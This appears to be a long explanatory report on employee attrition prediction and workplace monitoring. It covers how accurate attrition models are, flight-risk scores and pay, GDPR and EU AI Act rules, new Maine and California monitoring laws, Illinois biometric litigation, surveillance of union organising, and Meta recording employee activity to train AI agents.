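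The model is right about 700 leavers and 7,200 stayers, which makes it 79% accurate. Labelling everyone a stayer would be 90% accurate but find no leavers, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the useless method. A vendor can also raise recall by flagging more people, which usually lowers precision. Mazo, Nogueira Júnior and colleagues (2025) prioritised recall in *Predicting Employee Turnover Using Personality Assessment*, which combined personality profiles with data from real companies.

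### Fictional workers and real ones

Many papers on attrition models use a public sample of 1,470 employee records from IBM. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on personnel software, quotes the sample's description, "a fictional dataset created by IBM". Researchers have still drawn conclusions about real people from it. *IBM Employee Attrition Analysis* (2020) set out to find the main reasons why employees resign, and reported that frequent travellers had an attrition rate 2.4 times that of people who rarely travel. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) tested language models on the same records. Such tests can compare methods, but they find patterns that IBM's staff put there.

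Results on real workforces are more modest. *Predicting voluntary employee turnover using core employee data* (van Bekhoven, 2017), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used the records of a company with about 5,200 staff. Van Bekhoven trained models on one six-month period and tested them on the next, in which 9.5% of employees resigned. The best model would find 50 of about 500 leavers by flagging 200 people, while random guessing would require flagging about 526 to find as many. The model's average precision across all recall levels was 17%, which van Bekhoven called "hardly usable in practice".

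Van Bekhoven's data had no information on pay, performance or job satisfaction, so a model with better inputs could do better. Rombaut and Guerry (2018), in *Predicting voluntary turnover through human resources database analysis*, concluded that personnel records give valuable predictions. They used a measure called AUC, the chance that the model gives a random leaver a higher score than a random stayer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Van Bekhoven points out that a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false warnings when few people leave.

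*Employee turnover in multinational corporations* (Veglio, Romanello and Pedersen, 2025) reports an AUC of 0.745, which it calls moderate, for a model of 2,932 telecoms employees in Norway and Denmark. Country was the strongest predictor, followed in Denmark by how much freedom people had in their work, which an employer can change. In Norway, the model identified women with very varied jobs as a group likely to leave. An employer that responded by giving women fewer opportunities would be discriminating by sex.

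The best figures on who will quit come from hiring. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studies a platform that asks applicants for warehouse, driving and shop jobs in Mexico 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. For each of three large employers, a separate model uses the answers to predict who will stay longer than 90 days. At its own firm, each model ranked a random stayer above a random leaver at least 85% of the time, but it did no better than chance at the other two.

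The answers therefore show how well a person fits a particular employer, not whether they are loyal in general. An applicant who scores poorly on one firm's model might do well at another firm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which managers treat a low retention score as evidence of poor diligence. Even a good forecast doesn't justify that inference or prove that rejecting low scorers improves hiring. An employer that has only seen how the people it hired turned out also can't assume that the model works for everyone who applies.

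### Scores for people, forecasts for groups

Vendors now sell both individual scores and group forecasts. Oracle's documentation describes a prediction for each current employee's job. Qualtrics' *Employee retention software* promises to predict flight risk "weeks in advance", but its illustration rates whole departments, with engineering at high risk and marketing at medium. Workday's *Employee Retention Software* uses employee feedback to forecast risk for groups. The company leaves it to customers to ensure that their use of these forecasts doesn't cause discrimination.

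Crunchr, which supplied van Bekhoven's data, argues against scoring individuals at all. Its *Predicting Employee Turnover* says that ordinary personnel records can't produce reliable individual scores, and recommends group forecasts instead, such as "between 35 and 45" departures among 250 high-performing salespeople. Crunchr sells analytics to personnel departments, so it isn't neutral, but van Bekhoven's thesis supports it on this point.

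Crunchr cites a meta-analysis by Rubenstein and colleagues that identified 17 predictors of resignation, only two of which are normally in a company's core personnel system. The strongest include job satisfaction, commitment and whether someone is looking for another job. Conflict between work and private life also raises the risk. An employer that wants more accurate individual scores therefore has to find out more about how people feel and what they do outside work. Group forecasts avoid much of this, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

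### Who gets the raise

A flight-risk score can also affect what people earn. Suppose replacing an employee costs $20,000 and a raise costs $3,000 a year. Two people do the same job equally well, but a raise would affect them differently.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of leaving this year without a raise | 35% | 5% |
| Risk with a raise | 15% | 0% at best |
| Expected saving | 20% of $20,000 = $4,000 | at most 5% of $20,000 = $1,000 |
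| Cost of the raise | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Result for the employer | gains $1,000 | loses at least $2,000 |

An employer that considers only these costs gives the raise to A. At these costs, a raise pays for itself only if it cuts the risk of resignation by more than 15 percentage points, so nobody whose risk is below 15% can qualify, however good their work. In the company of 10,000, the 7,500 people the model didn't flag have an average risk of 4%.

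Private circumstances often make people unlikely to resign. Someone may care for a parent who lives nearby, have children settled at the local school, or need the employer's health insurance for a sick partner. Even without this information, a model can partly infer it from a short commute, marital status and long tenure. If the employer uses the predictions to set pay, workers who can't easily move earn less for the same work.

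Even someone who is very likely to resign may not get a raise, since it would be wasted on, for example, a person moving abroad with a partner. The employer needs to predict how much a raise would change someone's decision, which is harder than predicting the decision. Statisticians call this uplift modelling, and the cleanest way to do it is to give raises to a random group and compare how many of them leave with how many of the others do. Evy Rombaut, who co-wrote the 2018 study of personnel records, published an article in 2020 on applying the method to retention.

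At least one large employer, IBM, has included replacement costs in individual pay recommendations, but this doesn't show that it underpaid people who were unlikely to leave. IBM says its pay tool also takes account of market rates and helps to avoid underpaying anyone, and that employees can see the pay range for their skills. But Gherson said the retention programme left out low performers and concentrated on people with skills in high demand.

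Before prediction models, managers gave raises to employees they feared losing, usually after someone threatened to leave. A model could make this fairer to people who never make such threats. It could equally let an employer identify, among thousands of people at once, those who will accept less pay.

### When a score helps and when it hurts

The same prediction can lead to very different treatment. IBM's system flagged a software engineer who had been promoted more slowly than three women from the same university course. Her manager didn't know that she was comparing herself with them. IBM gave her more mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, says it uses attrition modelling to approach employees early. People Matters' *TCS* gives the example of the company helping an employee look for a job when their spouse is moving to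 another city.

Both accounts come from the employers, and the second requires the company to know about a spouse's plans. An employee who volunteers those plans to get a transfer is in a much better position than one whose employer infers them.

HP's analysis could be useful without individual scores. Across the company, promotions reduced the risk of leaving, but in the team that managed salespeople's pay, people who had been promoted more often were more likely to quit unless they had also received a larger pay rise. HP could have fixed this by giving a proper raise with every promotion, without telling a manager that any particular person might leave.

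A high score is harmful when managers treat it as disloyalty. A manager might refuse to pay for a flagged employee's training because a competitor would benefit, or pass them over for a long project. In the company of 10,000, this would affect 1,800 people who had no intention of leaving. Some of them might then leave because of it, which would make the model's predictions about them look correct.

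Who is harmed by false warnings depends on how the employer responds. If it gives raises to everyone it flags, the raises cost $7.5 million, which it recovers only if they prevent at least 375 of the 700 resignations. The employer therefore has a strong reason to check whether the model works. If it withholds training instead, workers bear most of the harm, and nobody is likely to complain because the workers probably don't know about the score. Most American employers could do this legally unless it amounted to discrimination or retaliation. California's legislature considered a 2026 bill, SB 947, on automated decisions about workers.

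### Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The only exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For years, a company could try to avoid the article by having a person sign off on the software's result.

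In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies that score people to disclaim responsibility for decisions based on those scores (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had merely supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

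The same reasoning could apply to an attrition model. IBM writes that managers can override its pay tool but tend to follow its recommendations. If managers in Europe also tended to follow recommendations based on a flight-risk score, a worker could argue that the software had in effect set their pay. The employer could reply that SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. The Court was worried that the lender might be unable to explain the score while the agency had no duty to do so, and this gap doesn't arise when the employer both produces the score and makes the decision. The Court does not appear to have ruled on an employer's scores for its own staff.

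The worker would also have to show a significant effect. Losing a promotion or a $3,000 raise could reasonably count, but a manager's friendly chat after an alert would not. If Article 22 applies, the employer will struggle to justify the practice. Managers can set pay without a flight-risk score, so the score isn't necessary for the contract, and consent is rarely valid at work.

Even when a person makes the decision, the employer must still meet the GDPR's usual requirements on purpose, legal ground and data minimisation. A flight-risk score is personal data, so workers can ask for a copy. They can also object to it if the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground.

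In February 2025, a second ruling, C-203/22, strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result. A formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A worker who knew they had been scored could use this right to learn that a long commute had raised their score.

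The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which countries had to write into national law by June 2026, may be more useful against individualised pay. It lets workers ask for the average pay of people doing the same work, broken down by sex, and requires employers to set pay by objective, gender-neutral criteria. If raises based on flight risk went mostly to men, the figures could show the gap even if nobody had found the model, but they would show much less if the people losing out were carers of both sexes.

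### The AI Act's ban and its postponed duties

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes a system that would probably break the ban in Europe. A Chinese technology company used four ceiling cameras to score the facial expressions of 49 staff over 30 months, as part of a wellbeing programme. The staff had consented and could opt out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, general monitoring of stress or wellbeing doesn't qualify for the Act's medical and safety exception, and consent doesn't lift the ban.

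Sun also tested whether employees' emotions in their first 30 days predicted that they would leave. One method gave an AUC of 0.79, but it mixed up people who left with people who had been there only a short time. A stricter method, which compared people still at risk of leaving at the same point, gave 0.52 on a similar scale, barely better than chance. The emotion software also seemed unreliable, since it rated neutral Asian faces as angry far too often.

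According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. It does not cover software that looks for signs of unhappiness in the wording of emails or survey answers, or a model that predicts resignations from pay and commute times.

For those models the Act relies on its rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of employment. Several of these rules would address weaknesses in the cases above:

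- Developers must state how accurate a system is and which measure they used, so "95% accurate" would need a definition.
- They must train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, which HP did not do.
- They must assign people with the competence and authority to oversee it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Because this right covers only high-risk systems, workers may not be able to use it until December 2027.

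The duties may not apply to some attrition models even after that date. A forecast for a whole department, used only to plan recruitment, probably isn't high-risk. The Commission's guidelines also suggest that some simple statistical methods, including certain uses of logistic regression, aren't AI. For private employers, systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

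## What Maine and California enacted in 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act to regulate employers that score their staff's risk of resigning. Congress last legislated broadly on electronic eavesdropping in 1986, and states have since filled some of the gaps. In 2026 Maine's first law on workplace monitoring took effect, and California enacted three more.

### The federal law from 1986

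The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) forbids people to intercept phone calls, emails and other messages on purpose, or to open stored messages without authorisation. Employers can usually rely on one of three exceptions:

- One party to the message has consented. A worker who signs a policy that allows monitoring has normally done so.
- The employer listens through its ordinary phone equipment for a business reason.
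- The employer runs the email or messaging system itself, so it may read what is stored there.

Under the business exception, an employer may listen to a private call only until it realises that the call is private. An appeal court set this limit in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), under the wiretap law that ECPA later updated. A supervisor had listened to a saleswoman's lunchtime call with a friend and learned that she had been to a job interview elsewhere.

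Workers can sue under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), the owners of an Arkansas liquor store suspected an employee of involvement in a burglary and secretly recorded 22 hours of her calls, many of them intimate. The owners had to pay $40,000 in damages.

ECPA protects communications, so it does little about much modern monitoring, such as location tracking, photographs of home workers and activity scores. Its definition of electronic communications excludes signals from tracking devices, and a silent webcam picture or a count of active seconds isn't a message.

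### Four states that require notice

Connecticut, Delaware and New York already had notice laws when Maine passed its own. Gilligan, Silver and colleagues explain in *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring* that the four laws differ in how employers must tell their staff.

| State | In force since | What the employer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
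| Connecticut | 1998 | Give written notice and put up a poster | Up to $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |
| Delaware | 2001 | Get the worker's acknowledgement once, or show a notice every day they use the company's email or internet | $100 per violation |
| New York | 2022 | Give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgement and put up a poster | Up to $500, rising to $3,000 for a third offence |
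| Maine | July 2026 | Tell applicants at interview, and tell staff before monitoring starts and then in writing every year | $100 to $500 per violation |

Connecticut lets employers monitor workers without notice if they reasonably suspect misconduct and expect monitoring to produce evidence of it. The state's Supreme Court also weakened the law for workers in *Gerardi v. City of Bridgeport* (2010) by holding that only the labour commissioner can enforce it. The city had put GPS devices in fire inspectors' cars without telling them and then disciplined two of them, but the inspectors could not sue under the notice law.

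### How Maine's law took shape

Maine's law, LD 61, goes further than the other three because it restricts some monitoring even when the employer gives notice. Amy Roeder, the state representative who proposed it, had earlier tried a much stricter approach. An early text of that bill, the Maine Legislature's *LD 949*, would have allowed monitoring only where it was "strictly necessary" for health and safety or data security, and only by the least invasive means. These limits are close to what European regulators demand.

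Representative Amy Roeder told legislators that some tools can predict whether an employee will ask for a raise or leave (*Testimony of Representative Amy Roeder*, 2025). She accepted that employers sometimes need to monitor workers, and gave the example of tow truck cameras that help settle damage claims.

The state opposed the bill as an employer. In *Testimony of Michael J. Dunn*, Dunn explained for the state's personnel office that it can ask the state's IT service to track an unproductive employee's computer activity without the employee's knowledge. Such tracking had exposed people who ran private businesses during working hours. Dunn also objected that a right to sue would let employees turn a dispute about poor work into one about monitoring. His argument for secret tracking is reasonable, since someone who knows that tracking has started can behave for a few weeks.

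As introduced, the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate Employer Surveillance to Protect Workers* (2025) would have let workers sue and would have banned all audiovisual monitoring in their homes. Legislators removed the right to sue and added an exception for monitoring that the job requires. The bill became law without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026), and took effect on 29 July.

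### Testing Maine's exception on two home workers

The Maine Department of Labor's *Maine State Labor Standards* (2026) describes two limits that apply in addition to notice. Employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home, personal vehicle or property unless they require it "for duties of the job". They also may not put data-collecting apps on an employee's own device without permission.

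A nurse who sees patients by video from home has to keep the camera on during appointments, so the exception easily covers that. It is less clear whether the exception covers recording the appointments to assess the nurse, because treating a patient doesn't require a recording. The clinic could argue that supervision is part of safe nursing. It would have a much weaker case for keeping the camera on between appointments, when there is nobody to treat.

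For someone who processes insurance claims at home, Gilligan and colleagues think the exception should let an employer require video during work calls. But processing claims doesn't itself need a camera, and Verrill's *What Maine's New Employer Surveillance Law Means for Maine Employers* (2026) warns that an "always-on" webcam may be unlawful unless the duties require it. Verrill's caution carries some weight because the law firm advises employers.

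The ban's effect depends largely on who decides what a job requires. It would do very little if an employer could satisfy the exception by writing "keep your webcam on" into the job description, but it would protect most desk workers if a court asked whether the work could be done without the camera.

Both workers can still face a lot of monitoring. Screenshots show the screen, not the room, so employers probably only have to give notice of them. The same is probably true of activity percentages and lists of visited websites.

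### Phones, cars and login codes

Maine workers can refuse to have a tracking app on their own phones, and the Department of Labor states that employers may not punish people for using their rights under the law. Gilligan and colleagues point out that refusing may still have consequences. For example, an employer might not have to allow work email on a worker's personal phone if the worker rejects its security software.

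Employers can also avoid the problem by issuing their own phones, as Verrill suggests. The law protects a worker's own property much better than their free time. The two limits don't stop an employer from tracking a company phone in the evening, provided it has given notice. The law doesn't cover GPS on company vehicles, so an employer can record where a sales representative drives on a Sunday without telling them.

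The definition of monitoring is otherwise very broad. At a webinar in July, the Department of Labor indicated that multifactor authentication, such as a login code sent to a phone, may count, according to Bernstein Shur's *What Maine Employers Should Know About New DOL Guidance*. The department has promised further guidance, and formal rules are expected to follow. If login codes count, almost every office employer will have to give notice. The department's summary requires employers to disclose only that they monitor, so a company that takes screenshots could then send the same notice as one that only secures its email. A general notice might also let the state keep tracking individual employees without telling them when the tracking starts.

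The fines are small, though Verrill notes that "each violation" could mean each employee, tool or incident. An employer that forgot to give 200 employees their annual notice would owe at most $500 if that counts as one violation, but up to $100,000 if each employee counts separately. A separate 2026 law may matter more because it lets the department fine employers up to $1,000 a day if they fail to correct a violation after their appeals have run out. It appears to cover the monitoring rules too, so an employer that kept an unlawful webcam running for 30 days after that point could owe up to $30,000.

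The department still has to find the violation. The Maine Legislature said in its cost estimate for the bill that it could not tell whether the department could handle compliance without affecting its other work.

### How California's AB 1331 shrank

California's first 2026 law, AB 1331, began as a much broader attempt to stop employers from monitoring workers in their free time. Assembly member Sade Elhawary introduced it in 2025 with the state labour federation's backing. The table compares two drafts, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1331* (2025) and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* (2025), with the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026).

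| | April 2025 draft | June 2025 draft | Enacted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places at work | Bathrooms, changing areas, breakrooms, cafeterias, smoking areas and others | Six kinds of staff area, with safety cameras allowed in breakrooms and cafeterias | Bathrooms |
| Homes and personal cars | Monitoring only if strictly necessary | No specific limit | No limit |
| Off-duty hours | Workers may switch off or leave behind devices | Workers may leave devices behind | No rule |
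| Who can enforce it | State labour commissioner, prosecutors and workers | Commissioner and prosecutors | Commissioner and prosecutors |
| Penalty per violation | $500 per employee | $500 per employee | Up to $500 |

Elhawary argued that workers' only chance to discuss pay and conditions together is often during off-duty moments at work, such as in breakrooms and bathrooms. The firefighters' union added that people could lose their jobs over things they thought they were doing in private.

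Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that cafeterias may hold hundreds of people at once and that theft, harassment and fights happen there. The June draft let employers look at breakroom footage only if a worker, the police or a court asked for it, which would have made it hard to respond to a panic button in real time. Counties feared that the bill would cover Teams, Slack and GPS in public vehicles, and asked how it would work for staff on call.

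These are good objections to some of the rules on breakrooms and company vehicles, but they are much weaker against the rules on homes, because the April draft already allowed any monitoring there that was strictly necessary. Legislators could also have exempted company vehicles, as Maine did. Instead, they had removed the provisions on homes and personal cars by June 2025, and a later amendment removed the off-duty rules and left bathrooms as the only protected staff area. Summaries based on the 2025 drafts therefore greatly overstate what the law covers.

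### What the bathroom law adds

California already banned audio and video recording in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms, according to Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026). From 1 January 2027, AB 1331 extends the restroom ban to other tools, such as location trackers and sensors. Employees may also leave devices outside, unless they must by law stay available during breaks. Employers can still require them to carry an identity badge or alarm that doesn't record sound or video and has no built-in AI.

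The final text allows employers to check devices for "the one-time entry and exit of bathrooms". The June 2025 draft had a similar rule but forbade employers to use it to monitor how often someone used the bathroom. The final text omits that condition, so an employer that counts visits by badge now has a better defence.

The law would also do little about the system the Assembly committee used as its main example. Amazon workers had alleged that the company counted bathroom visits as "time off task" and could dismiss someone for 120 minutes of it in a day. A worker could leave the scanner outside the bathroom, but the gap between scans would still show. California's 2022 law on warehouse quotas helps more, since it forbids quotas that keep people from using the bathroom.

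### Emotions and brain signals

The second law, AB 1883, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI monitoring tools to recognise or predict someone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would also have restricted facial recognition and software that infers a worker's religion or disability, and would have let workers sue.

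California's wording on emotions is in one way broader than the EU's ban, which covers only inferences from biometric data. California's law should therefore also cover AI that looks for unhappiness in employees' emails, and it could also apply to software that tells call-centre staff to sound happier. Burger King's headset chatbot may fall outside the law if it only counts the words "please" and "thank you", because politeness isn't an emotional state.

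The law doesn't prohibit monitoring tools used "to ensure safety", and it doesn't define safety or require the tool to be necessary. The Australian mining company's fatigue headbands would probably be allowed. An employer might also claim that it analyses employees' moods to prevent violence at work, and the Labor Commissioner or a court would have to decide whether the law allows that.

### A human check on dismissals

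SB 947 regulates automated decisions, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", as HR Dive reported. The new version requires notice only after certain decisions. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), works as follows when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone:

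1. The employer may not rely on software alone.
2. If it relies mainly on a software score or recommendation, a person must corroborate the result, using either the data behind it or other evidence, such as the employee's work or a manager's evaluation.
3. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
4. The employer must tell the employee in writing, along with the decision, that it relied mainly on software and that a person checked the result.
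5. The employee can ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the software used.

The second step has a weakness. Suppose a salesperson has an activity percentage of 10% because she spends her days on the phone, and her company decides to dismiss her. A reviewer could confirm from the keyboard data that she rarely typed and treat the percentage as corroborated. The percentage is correct, although it doesn't measure how well she sells. A careful reviewer would call it misleading and look at her sales, but the law doesn't require reviewers to check them.

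The burden of proof helps employees more. Once someone shows that the employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely mainly on the software or that it followed the rules. That will be difficult for an employer that keeps no record of its review. The law excludes plain databases and calculators, so pharmacist Lannie Duong's managers, who asked about the length of her appointments, might not have to do any of this. It covers statistical models as well as AI, including a simple attrition model.

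The human check applies to discipline and dismissal, but not to pay, training, promotion or hiring, so a company could still refuse someone a raise because of a low flight-risk score. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced would have banned software that uses workers' personal information to predict what they will do. The final version only forbids employers from predicting that someone will exercise a legal right, such as joining a union, and then acting against them. Employers also may not use these systems to infer characteristics that discrimination law protects, which should include pregnancy.

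Late amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped most references to deactivating accounts, so delivery riders whom a platform lawfully treats as self-employed have none of these rights. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection against algorithmic management.

### Access and opt-out rights for employees

Some Californians have broader rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which has fully covered employees and job applicants since 2023. The law applies mainly to businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million and does not cover public employers. Workers can ask what information the business holds about them, get a copy, and have it corrected or, with many exceptions, deleted. They can forbid the business from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising.

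These rights could help someone whose employer uses one of the nine monitoring apps that researchers tested in 2026. The worker could request their screenshots and activity records from the employer and ask which kinds of outside companies receive their data. The rights are harder to use against a system the worker doesn't know about, although the business must disclose in advance what it collects.

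The CCPA's regulations on automated decisions cover hiring, pay, promotion, the allocation of work and dismissal, so they reach further than SB 947. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. They must explain the system before using it, tell workers on request how it was used to make a decision about them, and in some cases let them opt out. An employer need not offer the opt-out if it lets workers appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

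The regulations apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disagree. This could encourage real human review, but it could also lead employers to describe a routine signature as human review. California's separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to discriminatory software even when a manager makes the final decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to list every tool that scores or ranks workers.

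Workers can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. Otherwise they depend on the state's privacy agency and attorney general to enforce the law. In September 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly because it had not told job applicants about their privacy rights.

### What the right to sue did in Illinois

Illinois shows how much difference it can make to let people sue companies themselves. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company that wants someone's fingerprint or face scan to explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and to get a signed release. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over a deliberate or reckless one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that they don't have to show any further harm.

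Many workers sued over fingerprint clocks. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the burger chain White Castle, alleged that the company had scanned her fingerprint for years without valid consent. In 2023 a court ruled that every scan counted as a new violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 employees more than $17 billion. That was far out of proportion to the harm, and in 2024 legislators limited each person to one award. White Castle settled for $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee before legal fees.

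Texas has a similar biometric law but leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who first sued under it in 2022, 13 years after it took effect. That suit, against Meta over face recognition on Facebook, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement. A public authority can win very large sums, but it is unlikely to pursue an ordinary employer over a faulty consent form.

The Illinois law lets employers make signing the release a condition of the job, so workers who dislike fingerprint clocks gain information and a claim for damages, but no real right to refuse. Since January 2026, a separate Illinois law has required employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal to tell workers, and has forbidden them to use it in ways that discriminate.

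California employees may still have an indirect way to sue under the three new laws. The state's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties over many Labor Code violations and share 35% of the money with affected colleagues. All three laws are in the Labor Code, and none rules out such suits. AB 1883 mentions employees recovering a penalty, although legislators deleted the clause that expressly let them sue. If courts accept these claims, a $500 penalty would matter much more to a company with thousands of staff.

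### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override some of these protections by passing a national AI law. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

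Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies can't reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Employers that operate in several states already face this problem with notice laws, though Gilligan and colleagues think many can easily add Maine's requirements to their existing notices.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override since. If Congress did pass one, AB 1883 would be the most exposed of the 2026 laws because it covers only tools that use AI. SB 947 would be only partly exposed because it also covers ordinary statistics. Maine's limits on webcams and phone apps and California's bathroom law apply whether or not the technology uses AI, so an override confined to AI would probably leave most of them in place.

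## How monitoring shifts power between employers and workers

Restricting one tool, as Maine and California did, may barely change the balance of power between an employer and its staff. In a dispute about pay or discipline, each side's strength depends on what it knows and what it risks by pressing its case. Employers can learn things through monitoring that workers would rather keep private. Monitoring can also make workers afraid to organise and produce scores that are expensive to contest. Employers may keep using the data after a worker has left.

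### What the employer knows

In Bărbulescu's disciplinary dispute, his employer already had his messages when he denied using Messenger privately. He had to answer the accusation without knowing what evidence there was.

The effect of monitoring on pay talks is hard to judge. Suppose a worker asks for $55,000 but would stay for $50,000. An employer that can't tell whether she is bluffing may pay what she asks, while one with a reliable flight-risk score, which estimates how likely she is to quit, could safely refuse. Pay tools like IBM's give employers the means to do this, but nobody appears to have shown that an employer paid someone less because a model rated them unlikely to resign. Researchers would need the scores and raises of the same people to find out, and normally only the employer has both.

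### Organising under observation

Employers and their consultants have collected information about workers who might organise. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), who work for two American advocacy groups, describe how the firm IRI Consultants compiled details of hospital employees in 2021, including their finances, family backgrounds and spouses' jobs, and used them to score how likely each person was to support a union. Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, reportedly used a heat map to rate how likely a union campaign was in each of its shops. The ratings drew on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and the distance to a union office, so a shop could be rated as high-risk before anyone there had thought of organising.

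Frerick and colleagues cite surveys in which union organisers reported electronic surveillance in 14% of union elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021. The true figures could be lower, because organisers aren't neutral, or higher, because they can miss hidden monitoring.

*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. It found that employers in all three campaigns used technology to monitor workers, keep them apart, send them anti-union messages and replace strikers. The researchers chose these campaigns because technology had played a significant role in them, and they did not seek the employers' side. The team also included an organiser from the Boston campaign. The study is therefore useful for understanding how employers use technology against unions, but it can't show how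 often they do.

This evidence doesn't measure how many workers kept quiet out of fear. Comparing union elections with and without surveillance wouldn't measure it either, because employers probably monitor most closely where union support is strongest. Fear is still plausible, since some retail and food workers told the Shift Project that they suspected monitoring outside work.

### The price of contesting a score

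In the Foodinho case, riders with low scores lost work and could not trace a bad rating to an order, so a rider who suspected a mistake had little to base a complaint on.

Even with good evidence, a lawsuit may cost a worker more than it recovers. Suppose a wrong score costs a worker a $3,000 raise, and a lawyer would charge $20,000. If each side pays its own legal costs, as is usual in the United States, the worker loses $17,000 by suing and winning. If the same error affects 500 people, they lose $1.5 million in total and a joint case makes sense, but they first have to discover the score and find each other.

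*Why every click you make at work*, an analysis by an Irish academic published by RTÉ, argues that most workers can't risk being the test case for challenging workplace monitoring. It recommends that they coordinate data requests and questions through unions or staff representatives. A manager may see one worker who requests her file as a troublemaker, but this is less likely if 200 people request theirs in the same week.

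### Data that outlasts the job

H&M kept notes on its staff for years, and Foodinho did the same with chat records, so both could easily remain on file after a worker resigned. It is much less clear whether such records harm people later. Researchers who tested nine monitoring apps did not see worker data reach another employer.

An AI model learns from records by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and deleting the records afterwards doesn't undo the adjustments. A former employee's work could therefore keep helping the company, possibly by teaching software to do the job. Meta's staff faced this prospect in 2026.

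### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told US-based employees that it was installing a program called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. The program recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots, according to a Reuters report cited in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Meta wanted to train AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, on examples of how people use things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The company said it would not use the data to assess employees' performance.

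The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff there was "no option to opt out" of tracking on a work laptop. In another memo he described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. Meta was about to cut around 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce.

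Meta's click-tracking tool covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a Reuters report published by Allwork.Space. Only computers in the United States had the software, but it also captured emails and chats that colleagues in other countries sent to their users. Carolan (2026) writes that EU privacy law doesn't permit this kind of tracking of Meta's European staff. Their messages to US colleagues could still end up in the data.

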